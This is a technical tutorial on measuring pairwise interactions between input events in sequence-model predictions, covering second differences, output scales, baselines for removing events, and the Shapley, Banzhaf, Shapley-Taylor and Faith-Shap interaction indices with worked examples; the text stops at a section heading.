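# Attributing a sequence model's predictions to interactions between pairs of input events

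## What it means for two events to interact in a prediction

A sequence model is a machine-learning model that takes an ordered series of items and computes a prediction from them. A language model takes words and predicts the next one. A clinical risk model might use a patient's dated diagnoses and prescriptions to estimate the chance that the patient will return to hospital. Other models use the nucleotides in a stretch of DNA or the entries in a computer's log. Each item is an event, and one input can contain from a handful of events to many thousands.

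To explain a model's prediction, people usually start with attributions, which score how much each event contributed to it. In a film review that a model rates as positive, for example, "delightful" might get +2 and "overlong" −0.5. Because each score belongs to a single event, the scores can't show an effect that two events have only in combination. The standard example is "not", which raises the rating in "not bad" and lowers it in "not good", but a score for "not" alone leaves out the word it acted on.

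An interaction is the joint effect of two events on a prediction, beyond their separate effects. Its measured value depends on two choices independent of the pair itself, namely what the model receives in place of an absent event and which quantity counts as the output.

### The value function

To find out what an event contributes, an analyst removes it and looks at how the prediction changes. Most models cannot accept an input with a missing event, so the analyst replaces the event with a baseline, which may be a special mask token, a vector of zeros, or another event drawn at random.

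Let N be the set of all events in the input and S a subset of it. The value function v(S) is the model's output when we keep the events in S and replace the rest with their baselines. So v(N) is the ordinary prediction, and v(∅) is the output when every event is replaced. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing explanation methods fit this scheme and differ in three choices: how they remove events, which output they examine, and how they summarise the effects. The first two choices determine v, so if they make v measure the wrong thing, the choice of summary cannot correct it.

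The output has to be a single number, which for a classifier is usually the score for one class. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for language models that classify table rows written out as text, instead defines v(S) as the similarity between the class probabilities under S and those under the full input. An interaction is then a joint contribution to recovering the original prediction, whatever it was, rather than to the score for one class.

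*llmSHAP* (2025) notes that v(S) is random when a model samples its answers, and averages it over several draws. The noise affects interactions more than single-event scores because measuring an interaction takes four such averages. If their errors are independent and equally large, the interaction has twice the standard error of any one average.

### The second difference

Take two events i and j, and a context S that contains neither. Run the model four times: with both events, with only i, with only j, and with neither. The second difference is

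Δij(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, treat this as the discrete counterpart of a second derivative. Regrouping the terms makes the meaning plainer:

Δij(S) = [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})] − [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The first bracket is the effect of adding i when j is present, and the second is the effect of adding i when j is absent. If the two are equal, j does not change the effect of i, and the second difference is zero. Swapping i and j leaves the formula unchanged, so an interaction has no direction.

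Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, give a geometric version. The four inputs sit at the corners of a rectangle, and the model's output is the height above each corner. The second difference is zero exactly when one flat plane passes through all four points. Even a single ReLU, a common neural network function that returns its input when positive and zero otherwise, can make the second difference nonzero. If two events are each coded as −1 when absent and 1 when present, applying ReLU to their sum gives heights of 0, 0, 0 and 2, so the second difference is 2.

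The total change from adding both events to S equals the effect of adding i alone, plus the effect of adding j alone, plus the second difference Δij(S).

A second difference measures the interaction between two events in one context, and the result can change with the context. In "not very bad", "very" and "bad" interact differently when "not" is present than when a baseline has replaced it, and neither context is obviously the right one to use. Researchers therefore tend to average second differences over many contexts, using different rules to weight the contexts.

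### What the sign means

Suppose a sentiment model reads "this movie was not bad" and outputs the log-odds of a positive review, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative". An output of zero means the two are equally likely. As an invented but plausible example, the output might be 0 with both words replaced, −0.5 with only "not" present, −3 with only "bad" present, and +1 with both present. The separate effects add up to −3.5, but the actual output is +1. The second difference is therefore 4.5, which is larger in size than the effect of either word alone.

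*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) compares two trained models on the same sentence using Integrated Hessians, the paper's interaction measure based on second derivatives. DistilBERT, a compact language model pretrained on a large body of text, rated the sentence positive with 98.2% confidence, and its interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A smaller convolutional network trained from scratch rated the sentence negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". This is only one example, but the interactions show where the second model went wrong, which was in failing to pick up the negation.

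Dhamdhere and colleagues examined a hundred film-review sentences with a convolutional sentiment model and found several kinds of interacting pair. The negation in "won't be disappointed" had an interaction equal to 0.778 of the total change in output. "Both" strengthened "inspiring", with a smaller interaction of 0.1. The interaction of 0.48 between "A" and "crisp" at the start of a review was less expected, and "A" had almost no effect of its own there. These figures are averages over contexts.

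An interaction can be positive even when both events, separately and together, lower the log-odds of the class in question. Suppose "bad" alone moves the log-odds by −2, "awful" alone by −2.5, and "bad, awful" by only −3, since the second word adds little to the first. The second difference is −3 + 2 + 2.5 = +1.5. Tsang and colleagues object to methods that would display this pair as a positive contribution. They use second differences only to detect that a pair interacts, and for the pair's attribution they report v({i, j}) − v(∅), which here is −3. Their objection to the display seems right. The +1.5 correctly measures redundancy, but readers can't interpret it that way unless they also see the separate effects.

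So the meaning of the second difference's sign depends on the signs of the separate effects. When the signs agree, the events reinforce each other, which is called synergy. When the second difference has the opposite sign, the events overlap, and if it is large enough, they cancel. These terms are not settled in the literature. Dhamdhere and colleagues use "complementarity" for a text example in which the interaction opposes the separate effects, and "substitutes" for the same pattern in a model of house prices.

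The purest case of cancellation is the logical function XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. For example, a log monitor might give an alarm score of 1 (suspicious) when a log records only a file's opening or only its closing, and 0 (routine) when it records both or neither. The four values are then v(∅) = 0, v(open) = 1, v(close) = 1 and v(both) = 0, and the second difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

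Janizek and colleagues took a neural network that computes XOR and applied Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. With zeros as the baseline, the attributions were identical whether both events were on or both were off. Integrated Gradients scores must sum to v(N) − v(∅), which is 0 in either case, and two interchangeable events must share that sum equally, so each gets 0. The interaction distinguishes the two cases because it is negative when both events are on and zero when both are off.

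Some single-event scores fail differently. Removing either entry alone from the log that has both raises the alarm from 0 to 1, so each entry scores −1, unlike the result for an empty log. But an analyst who reads those scores will conclude that file openings make a log look safer, when an opening on its own sets off the alarm.

### Correlation, influence and interaction

Metformin is a common drug for type 2 diabetes. The following three statements about a diabetes diagnosis and a metformin prescription sound alike but are logically independent. First, the prescription often follows the diagnosis in patients' records. Second, the diagnosis raises a model's estimated probability that the next event will be the prescription. Third, the two events together change a model's estimated probability of readmission by more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

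The first is correlation, a property of the data that is independent of any model. The second is influence, the directed effect of one event on the model's prediction of another. The influence of event i on event j is u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S), where u is the model's output for j. Only i is removed, and its effect on j need not equal j's effect on i. The third is interaction, in which both events are inputs, the output is some third quantity, and the order of the pair does not matter.

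Correlation between two events, or the influence of one on the other, is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to interact in a prediction. Suppose the events are independent coin flips and the output is their XOR. The flips are uncorrelated, and in a well-trained model of the flips, neither affects the prediction of the other, yet their interaction on the output, measured as a second difference, is −2. Now suppose a readmission model adds 1 to its log-odds for the diagnosis and 0.5 for the prescription, and uses them in no other way. With a fixed baseline, their second difference in log-odds is zero, even if the two appear together in every record.

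*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026), a study of eight Gemma 3 language models, includes a prompt that illustrates an interaction in ordinary text. The prompt describes roasted vegetables with olive oil, lemon and honey butter, and the question is whether the recipe suits a vegan guest. The researchers mark "vegan" and "honey butter" as words that should interact. The recipe is unsuitable only because the guest is vegan and the dish contains honey butter, so changing either fact would make it suitable. This is true regardless of how often the two phrases appear together in the training text.

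Some direct evidence suggests that models' learned interactions differ from co-occurrence, although it concerns internal features instead of input events. *PolySAE* (2026) adds terms for pairs of features to a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers fitted this extended autoencoder to GPT-2 small and compared the strength of the pair terms with co-occurrence statistics on a million web texts. The two did not correlate strongly, and the researchers conclude that the terms do not simply encode co-occurrence. One pair joined a "coffee" feature to a "star" feature in contexts about Starbucks.

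### The scale of the output

Suppose a model's log-odds for some outcome are −4 when neither of two events is present, and each event adds 2. The log-odds are then −2 with one event and 0 with both, so the second difference is 0 − (−2) − (−2) + (−4) = 0, and the events do not interact in log-odds. As probabilities, the same four outputs are 0.018, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.500. Their second difference is 0.500 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018 = 0.28, which a reader who sees only the probabilities will report as a strong synergy.

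The conversion is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the result depends on where the pair happens to start. Here are the same two events, each still worth 2 in log-odds, from three starting points:

| Log-odds with neither event | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Second difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.28 |
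| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.28 |

The rest of the sequence determines the starting point, so on the probability scale the same pair of events can look synergistic in one patient's record, redundant in another's and unrelated in a third's, even though the model treats the pair the same way each time. Using log-probability instead gives yet another answer, with a second difference of about −0.46 for the first row.

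Epidemiologists have argued for decades over what counts as an interaction. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give an example using lung cancer. The risk was 0.0011 for people with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.0095 for smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.0067 for non-smokers with asbestos exposure, and 0.0450 for people with both. On the additive scale the interaction is positive, because the two exposures together raise the risk by 0.0299 more than the sum of their separate increases. On the multiplicative scale it is negative, because smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, but the two together multiply it by 40.9, which is less than the product. VanderWeele and Knol also cite a general result that if two exposures both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of these scales. Readers who are told that two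 events interact, but not on which scale, therefore learn little more than that both events matter.

In genetics, a large share of reported interactions comes from the choice of scale alone. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) looked for interactions between sex and polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic effects on a trait. Across 32 traits in UK Biobank, they found 188 significant interactions on the default scale. Taking logarithms removed 23% of them, and some power transformation removed 46%. For height, the interaction was highly significant in centimetres (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹) but not significant in log-centimetres (p = 0.09). The same mechanism applies to sequence models, although no count in this form exists for them and the percentages need not carry over.

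Some interactions persist under any rescaling that keeps the order of the outputs, and Costantino and colleagues give XOR as the simplest example. If adding i raises the output when j is absent and lowers it when j is present, any strictly increasing transformation preserves the direction of both changes. The second difference is the change with j present minus the change with j absent, so it stays negative on every such scale. "Not bad" has the opposite reversal, since in the numbers above "not" changes the log-odds by −0.5 without "bad" and by +4 with it, so its second difference stays positive. "Bad, awful" has no such reversal, and a scale that stretches the lower end of the range far enough would make its redundancy disappear. Checking for a reversal requires no further model evaluations once the four outputs are available.

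For the rest, someone has to choose between log-odds and probability. The usual argument for log-odds is that many classifiers add up evidence on that scale and only then convert the total into a probability. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends explaining the output before that conversion, because probabilities are not additive in general. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) works out a case where an input's attribution depends on that input alone when the output is in log-odds, but also on all the other inputs when it is in probability.

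VanderWeele and Knol give a good argument for measuring interaction on the probability scale. Suppose a drug raises the chance of cure from 0.02 to 0.05 in people with one genotype and from 0.04 to 0.10 in people with another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. But treating a hundred people would cure three more in the first group and six more in the second. The change in probability is what matters when a decision depends on the prediction. Log-odds are the better choice for an analyst who wants to know how the model combines evidence. In either case, the report should state which scale was used.

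### Ways of removing an event

Three of the four terms in a second difference are computed on artificial texts or patient histories in which one or both events are missing. Their meaning depends on what replaces the missing events.

An event in a sequence carries at least two pieces of information: that something happened at that point, and what it was. Replacing the event with a mask token keeps the first and removes the second, which shows what the model predicts when an event occurred there but its identity is unknown. A mask is a natural input for models that learned by filling in masked positions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) justifies masking on this basis, since its diffusion language model generates text by filling in masks and its mask token has therefore become a trained representation of missing information. Autoregressive models, which predict each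 token from the tokens before it, have no trained equivalent.

A model trained to guess masked words may partly restore the missing event from its neighbours. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) expects this to lower attribution scores, so it uses the token for unknown words instead of the mask token. Interaction scores have a similar problem. If the model can guess j from i, then v(S ∪ {i}) already includes some of the effect of j, and the pair will look more redundant than it is.

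Padding tokens, the filler that brings inputs to equal length, also hold the event's position open. Many systems tell the network to skip padding, so the event keeps its place but passes on no information. The analyst can get the same effect by setting to zero the attention weights that carry information out of the event. The simplest option is to replace the event's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, with a vector of zeros, as Dhamdhere and colleagues did for their sentiment model. The zeros are meant to signal that nothing is there, but whether the model treats them that way has to be tested, because in most embedding spaces zero is just a point that no real event occupies. Zero can be worse for a numerical input, where it may be a genuine and alarming value. *TabSHAP* gives the example of "Age: 50", where masking the digit 5 leaves a patient aged 0. The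 remedy there is to treat the field name and its value as one unit and drop them together. A medical event's code and date need to be handled as a unit in the same way.

Deleting an event without leaving a placeholder tests what the model would have predicted from a sequence in which the event never occurred, which is often what people want to know. But every later event moves up one place, and models that encode position respond to the move. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* shows that deleting a word disturbs the attention among the remaining words more than replacing it does. Deletion also affects timing. A model might receive visits on days 0, 30 and 90 as gaps of 30 and 60 days. If the middle visit is deleted together with its gap, the last visit moves to day 60. If the gap is recomputed from the dates, the model receives a 90-day gap between visits, which is itself clinically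 meaningful. In a gene, deleting one nucleotide shifts the boundaries of every three-letter codon after it.

Deleting events can create a spurious interaction. Suppose that the output depends slightly on the sequence length n through some function h. Deleting both events of a pair, then each in turn, adds h(n) − 2h(n − 1) + h(n − 2) to the second difference. This term is the same whichever two events are deleted, and it is zero only if h is linear over those three lengths.

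The remaining options replace the event with a real one. In independent resampling, the analyst draws substitutes from the whole dataset, ignoring the rest of the sequence, and averages the model's outputs. This compares the event with an arbitrary one in the same position. Each substitute is realistic on its own, but the combinations may be absurd, such as a prostate operation in the record of a pregnant patient. Conditional resampling avoids this by drawing only substitutes that fit the events still present, so it compares the event with what would typically occur in its place. A method in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) does this for single words. It masks the word, uses the language model BERT to assign a probability to each possible replacement, runs the model under study on every replacement above a probability threshold, and weights the outputs by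 those probabilities. Doing this for a pair requires the joint distribution of two missing words, which is harder to obtain. Even for single inputs, *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes estimating conditional distributions as more complex and more prone to error.

Researchers disagree about which of the two kinds of resampling to use. Covert and colleagues argue that conditional removal is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, describe the opposing view, which comes from Janzing and colleagues' work on causality. On this view, removing an event is an intervention and should break the event's ties to the others, so conditioning on the others is wrong in principle.

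Conditional resampling can make a correlation in the data appear as an interaction. Suppose events A and B always occur together, in half of all records, and the model's output is 1 for A plus 1 for B. A patient has both. Under independent resampling, v(∅) = 1, v(A) = v(B) = 1.5 and v(both) = 2, so the second difference is 0, as it should be for a model that only adds. Under conditional resampling, the presence of either event guarantees the other, so v(A) = v(B) = 2. The values of v(∅) and v(both) are unchanged, and the second difference is −1. If the model ignored B, conditional resampling would still give a second difference of −0.5.

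Whether that counts as an error depends on the question. *InstaSHAP* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that fixed baselines and independent resampling give too much weight to the model's algebra and too little to the data's statistics. The value −0.5 is a sensible answer to what information the two events share about the prediction, but it is misleading about whether the model combines them. A fixed baseline or independent resampling is the safer choice for answering that second question.

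That choice can produce input unlike anything in the training data, on which a model may behave erratically. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often removal produces such input. They altered the most important words in film-review sentences and counted the results that were less likely than 99% of the original sentences. For a Gemma-2b model that they had fine-tuned on the task, at most 2.3% of the altered sentences were this unlikely, whatever the method of removal. For the general-purpose instruction-tuned version of the same model, the share was 93% to 99% with a mask token, 97% to nearly 100% with the unknown-word token, 63% to 81% with attention set to zero, and 20% to 81% with erasure. The ranges reflect different ways of choosing which words to alter. These results cast doubt on the claim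 in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) that a mask token removes a word's meaning from a large language model's input without such artefacts, though the two studies used different models and mask tokens.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh reduced the share to between 1% and 11% by having a second language model write fluent replacements. Their replacements cannot serve directly as a baseline, because they instructed that model to shift the prediction towards another class, and a baseline must be neutral. The problem also grows with the number of events removed. A second difference computed with the rest of the sequence intact replaces at most two events, whereas one computed in an empty context compares inputs made up almost entirely of baselines.

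## Interaction indices from statistics and game theory

A pair of events in a sequence of n events has one second difference for each of its 2ⁿ⁻² contexts, or 262,144 for each pair of words in a twenty-word sentence. An interaction index combines these into a single number. Long before anyone tried to explain a language model, statisticians studied the related problem of which inputs of a model act together across a dataset. Game theorists asked how much each member of a group contributes to a joint result. Most indices for single predictions come from game theory, but the statistical measures are a simpler place to begin.

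### Splitting up a model's variance

Functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, writes a model's output as a sum of pieces. For a model F with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on,

F(x) = F₀ + Σ Fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ Fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

F₀ is the average output over the whole dataset. Fᵢ, the main effect of input i, is the average output at a given value of xᵢ, minus F₀. Fᵢⱼ is the average output at given values of both inputs, minus F₀, Fᵢ and Fⱼ, which leaves only the interaction between the two inputs. Terms for three or more inputs follow the same pattern, and the sum of all the terms equals F exactly.

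If the inputs are statistically independent, the pieces are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of F. The pairwise Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is the pair's share of that total:

Sᵢⱼ = Var(Fᵢⱼ) / Var(F).

Suppose a readmission model outputs 1 when a record contains both kidney disease and an ibuprofen prescription, and 0 otherwise. Each event occurs independently in half the records. The average output is 0.25, and each event's main effect is +0.25 when the event is present and −0.25 when it is absent. The pair's interaction term is +0.25 when the record has both events or neither, and −0.25 when it has only one. The two main effects and the interaction term each have a variance of 1/16, so the pair's Sobol index, its share of the total variance, is one third.

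If the model also adds 2 for a recent hospital stay, which occurs independently in half the records, the total variance rises from 3/16 to 19/16 and the Sobol index falls to about 5%, although the original pair's effect on the output is unchanged. If, in addition, kidney disease and ibuprofen each occur in only one record in a hundred, the index drops to about 0.01%, yet the second difference is still 1 for a patient who has both. This is a serious limitation for explaining one patient's prediction, because most events in most sequences are rare. The index also squares the joint effect, which removes its sign.

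### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, looked for interactions in models that add up many if-then rules. A rule that uses two inputs is not enough evidence of an interaction, because it may only reflect the main effects of correlated inputs (*Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre*, 2017). Friedman and Popescu therefore tested the output of the whole model for interactions, using partial dependence functions.

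To compute the partial dependence of F on input j at some value, set xⱼ to that value in every record, leave the other inputs alone, and average the outputs. The version for a pair sets two inputs at once. Friedman and Popescu shift each function so that its mean is zero. If j and k do not interact, the function for the pair, PDⱼₖ, is then simply the sum of PDⱼ and PDₖ. Their statistic measures how far this fails:

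H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [PDⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − PDⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − PDₖ(xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)²,

where i runs over the records. H² is 0 when the two effects add, and 1 when the inputs have only a joint effect, as in the XOR of two coin flips. For kidney disease and ibuprofen in the equal-frequency example it is 1/3, with or without the hospital stay, because the denominator contains only the pair's own effect. That helps a reader who wants to know how the pair works. It can mislead one who wants to know whether the pair matters, since two inputs that barely move the output can still have a high H².

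Noise in the fitted model makes H² positive even when there is no real interaction. To account for this, Friedman and Popescu refit the model many times on artificial datasets that contain no interactions and see how large the statistic gets by chance. Refitting is practical for a rule ensemble but not for a large language model. Partial dependence, like independent resampling, can also put an input value into a record where it makes no sense.

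### Applying these measures to sequences

Both measures need each input to mean the same thing in every record, as a blood pressure column does. Positions in a sequence usually don't meet this requirement. The seventh word of one film review has no particular relation to the seventh word of another, and a patient with four visits has no value for a fifth. Aligned DNA sequences are an exception, because position 40 can be the same site in all of them.

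In other cases, the analyst must first build a fixed set of inputs, usually one yes/no variable per event type, such as "the record contains an ibuprofen prescription". With yes/no inputs, partial dependence takes little compute. Each record needs four versions, so a thousand records need 4,000 model runs per pair.

But someone still has to define "yes" and "no". Changing a record that lists ibuprofen three times to "no" presumably means removing all three entries. Changing a record without ibuprofen to "yes" means inserting a prescription at some position and date, and that choice will affect the predictions of a model that is sensitive to order or timing. The variable also doesn't show whether ibuprofen was taken before or after the kidney diagnosis, which may be what a clinician cares about.

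Even with all this settled, the result describes a population. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that most work on interactions, including ANOVA, is about datasets, whereas their index is about individual inputs. For a single prediction, the value function v covers only the events of that one sequence, so they don't have to be aligned with events in other sequences.

### Möbius coefficients

Here is a sequence of three events, A, B and C, with invented outputs for every subset:

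| Events present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The Möbius coefficient of a set S is the contribution that appears only when every event in S is present:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

For a pair, this is the second difference in the empty context, so m(AB) = 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2. For the triple, it is 6 − 3 − 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 3. Event A has a coefficient of 1, and the remaining coefficients are zero. The model therefore adds 1 point when A is present, 2 more when A and B are both present, and 3 more when all three events are present.

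The coefficients of all the subsets of S add up to v(S), so the full set of coefficients determines v completely. The full set also satisfies every reasonable axiom. However, a twenty-event sequence has over a million coefficients, and people generally want to see only those for single events and pairs. If we stop at pairs in this example, the coefficients add up to 3 while the prediction is 6, so half of the prediction is unexplained. The truncated list therefore violates efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the total change in output.

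The other indices deal with this by sharing out the three-way term among the pairs, and they differ in how much each pair gets.

### What an index ought to satisfy

Game theorists already had a good answer for single players. To compute the Shapley value of an event, start with every event replaced, restore the events one at a time in random order, and note how much the output changes when the event in question arrives. The Shapley value is the average change over all orders. In the example it is 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. It is the only score for single events that satisfies four axioms:

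- **Linearity:** if one output is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry:** events that play identical roles get identical scores.
- **Dummy:** an event that never changes the output scores zero.
- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).

All four axioms extend naturally to pairs. The dummy axiom, for instance, also requires a score of zero for any pair that contains a dummy event. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) builds on a known result that any index satisfying linearity, symmetry and dummy is a weighted sum of the pair's second differences, with weights that depend only on how many events the context contains. Choosing an index for pairs therefore means choosing those weights. Adding efficiency does not determine them uniquely, as it does for single events, so researchers have had to add further requirements.

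### The Shapley interaction index

Guillermo Owen proposed this index for pairs in the 1970s, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to larger sets in 1999. For a context of t events, the weight is

t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!.

This gives every context size the same total weight and divides it equally among the contexts of that size. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure that fuses i and j into one artificial event, puts the events in random order, and takes the second difference in the context of whatever comes before the fused event. In the example, A and B have only two contexts. The second difference is 2 without C and 6 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 5 with C, so the index is their average, 3.5.

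Grabisch and Roubens get a unique index by adding a recursive axiom. For a pair, this axiom requires the interaction to equal the Shapley value of one event when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. With B always present, A contributes 3 if it is added before C and 6 if it is added after, for an average of 4.5. With B always absent, A contributes 1 in either order. The interaction is the difference, which is again 3.5.

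Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, consider this axiom less natural than the original four. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) reports the criticism that the axiom's only purpose is to make the index unique. It prefers to require that, if a group of events contributes nothing unless all its members are present, the group's interaction equals the score it would get as a single merged event. For pairs, the criticism seems overstated, because most people use "interaction" to mean something close to how much more event A is worth when event B is present.

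A stronger objection is that the index does not satisfy efficiency across single events and pairs. The single-event scores are ordinary Shapley values, which add up to 6. The pair scores of 3.5 for AB and 1.5 each for AC and BC add another 6.5. The excess can be much larger in longer sequences. For example, if the output is 1 when all of 100 events are present and 0 otherwise, each of the 4,950 pairs scores 1/99, so the pair scores add up to 50 for a prediction of 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues also found cases where the lack of efficiency led to interaction scores with seemingly wrong signs.

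An adjusted version, n-Shapley values, restores efficiency. When the explanation stops at pairs, it keeps the pair scores and subtracts half of each from the Shapley values of the two events involved. The single-event scores in the example become 0.5 for A and −0.5 each for B and C, and all the scores, including those for pairs, add up to 6. But B and C now have negative scores even though adding either of them never lowers the output, so B's score of −0.5 does not mean that B counts against the prediction.

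### The Banzhaf interaction index

John Banzhaf, a lawyer, developed the underlying idea in the 1960s to measure voting power. His index gives every context the same weight, which is 1/2ⁿ⁻² for a pair. The average is the same if a fair coin flip decides whether each of the other events stays. With three events, the pair AB has one context of each size, so it scores 3.5, as it does under the Shapley interaction index.

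The Banzhaf index satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and the recursive axiom, but it does not satisfy efficiency, even for single events. Here the single events score 2.75, 1.75 and 0.75, which add up to 5.25. The index instead satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that if we merge two events into one, the merged event's score is the sum of their separate scores. Merging A and B gives an event with a Banzhaf value of 4.5, which is 2.75 + 1.75. The merged event's Shapley value is also 4.5, but the separate Shapley values of A and B add up to 5. 2-efficiency could be useful for language models, which often split a word into several tokens, because the total score of a two-token word would not depend on whether the analyst masks it as one unit or two.

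The Banzhaf index is also directly linked to functional ANOVA. The link appears when ANOVA is applied to a dataset of copies of the sequence, with a coin flip deciding whether each event is masked. The ANOVA term for A and B is then plus or minus 0.875, a quarter of their Banzhaf index, and the pair's Sobol index is 0.875² divided by the total variance of 3.98, or 19%. Over these masked copies of a single input, the Sobol index is thus proportional to the square of the Banzhaf index, which also gives the interaction's sign.

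### The Shapley–Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues kept efficiency and dropped the recursive axiom. Their index requires the analyst to choose an order of explanation, which is the size of the largest sets that receive scores. At order 2, a single event scores v(i) − v(∅), its effect with everything else replaced. A pair scores a weighted average of its second differences:

I(ij) = (2/n) Σ Δij(T) / C(n − 1, t),

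where T runs over all contexts, t is the size of T, and C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. This again corresponds to a random order of events, but the context now contains only the events that come before both i and j. C comes before both A and B in a third of all orders. The context with C therefore has a weight of 1/3 and the empty one 2/3, and the index is (2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 5) = 3. AC and BC each score 1. With 1 for event A and 0 for B and C, the total is 6.

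The name comes from the Taylor series in calculus, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point and puts everything else into a final remainder term. Similarly, single events here get only what they contribute at the empty sequence, and the pairs absorb all the larger terms. Dhamdhere and colleagues turn this into a fifth axiom, interaction distribution. Suppose the output is non-zero only when all the members of some set are present. Then smaller subsets of that set must score zero, unless they are of the largest size that the explanation includes. Together with the original four, this axiom determines the index uniquely. (*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* also shows that a pair's Shapley–Taylor score can be split into two directional scores.)

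The drawback is that the single-event scores no longer account for context. B scores 0 because it has no effect alone, even though it adds 2 when A is present and 5 when both A and C are. In a long text, every single-word score would depend on the model's output for one real word surrounded by masks, which is very unlike ordinary input.

### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues start from another property of the Shapley value, which is that it solves a regression problem. Suppose we want to approximate v(S) for every subset S by adding up one number for each event in S. With suitable weights on the subsets, the numbers that minimise the squared error are the Shapley values. Faith-Shap extends this to pairs. It looks for a constant E(∅), a score E(i) for each event and a score E(ij) for each pair that minimise

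Σ μ(S) [v(S) − (E(∅) + the scores of all events and pairs inside S)]².

The weight of a subset with s events is proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], which is largest for nearly empty and nearly full subsets. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, so the fit must be exact on them, which guarantees efficiency. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other index based on such a regression satisfies all four axioms.

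In the example, the fit gives E(A) = 0.5, E(B) = E(C) = −0.5, E(AB) = 3.5 and E(AC) = E(BC) = 1.5. These scores add up to 6 and happen to equal the n-Shapley values. They reproduce v exactly for the empty and full sets and miss each of the other six values by 0.5. The Shapley–Taylor scores reproduce v exactly for single events but overestimate it by 1 for every pair, so their total squared error is 3, compared with 1.5 for the fit.

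Faith-Shap satisfies neither the recursive axiom nor interaction distribution. Its pair scores at order 2 are still averages of second differences. A practical disadvantage is that no such simple formula is known for the lower-order scores, as Fumagalli and colleagues note. B's score of −0.5 is a regression coefficient that compensates for overestimates elsewhere and has no meaning apart from the rest of the fit.

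If every subset has the same weight, including the empty and full ones, the regression produces the Faith-Banzhaf index instead. Its pair scores at order 2 are exactly the Banzhaf interaction indices. *Approximations of Lovasz extensions and their induced interaction index* (2007) had already noted that the Banzhaf interaction index can be derived from an approximation problem. In the example, every error is now 0.375, so Faith-Banzhaf fits the masked inputs better than before, but it fits the actual prediction less well, giving the full sequence a value of 5.625.

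Tsai and colleagues show that the differences matter with an example of eleven workers. One worker alone produces nothing. A group of two or more produces 1 unit per worker, minus p for every pair, because any two workers might fail to cooperate. They argue that sensible scores would be about 1 for each worker and −p for each pair. With p = 0.1, order-2 Faith-Shap gives 0.95 for each worker and −0.091 for each pair. For each pair, the Shapley interaction index is 0 and the Shapley–Taylor index is positive, at 0.1. With p = 0.2, all the Shapley–Taylor scores are zero, because the full team produces nothing and no worker produces anything alone.

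This is a fair warning about the Shapley–Taylor index, but the example doesn't show which index is right. At p = 0.1, a pair's second difference is +1.9 with nobody else present, −1.1 with one other worker, and −0.1 with two or more. The positive value is real because the task needs at least two people. An average can hide either this threshold or the friction between workers, and Faith-Shap hides the threshold. When second differences change sign between contexts, reporting the change would be more informative than defending any one average.

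### How the indices share out larger terms

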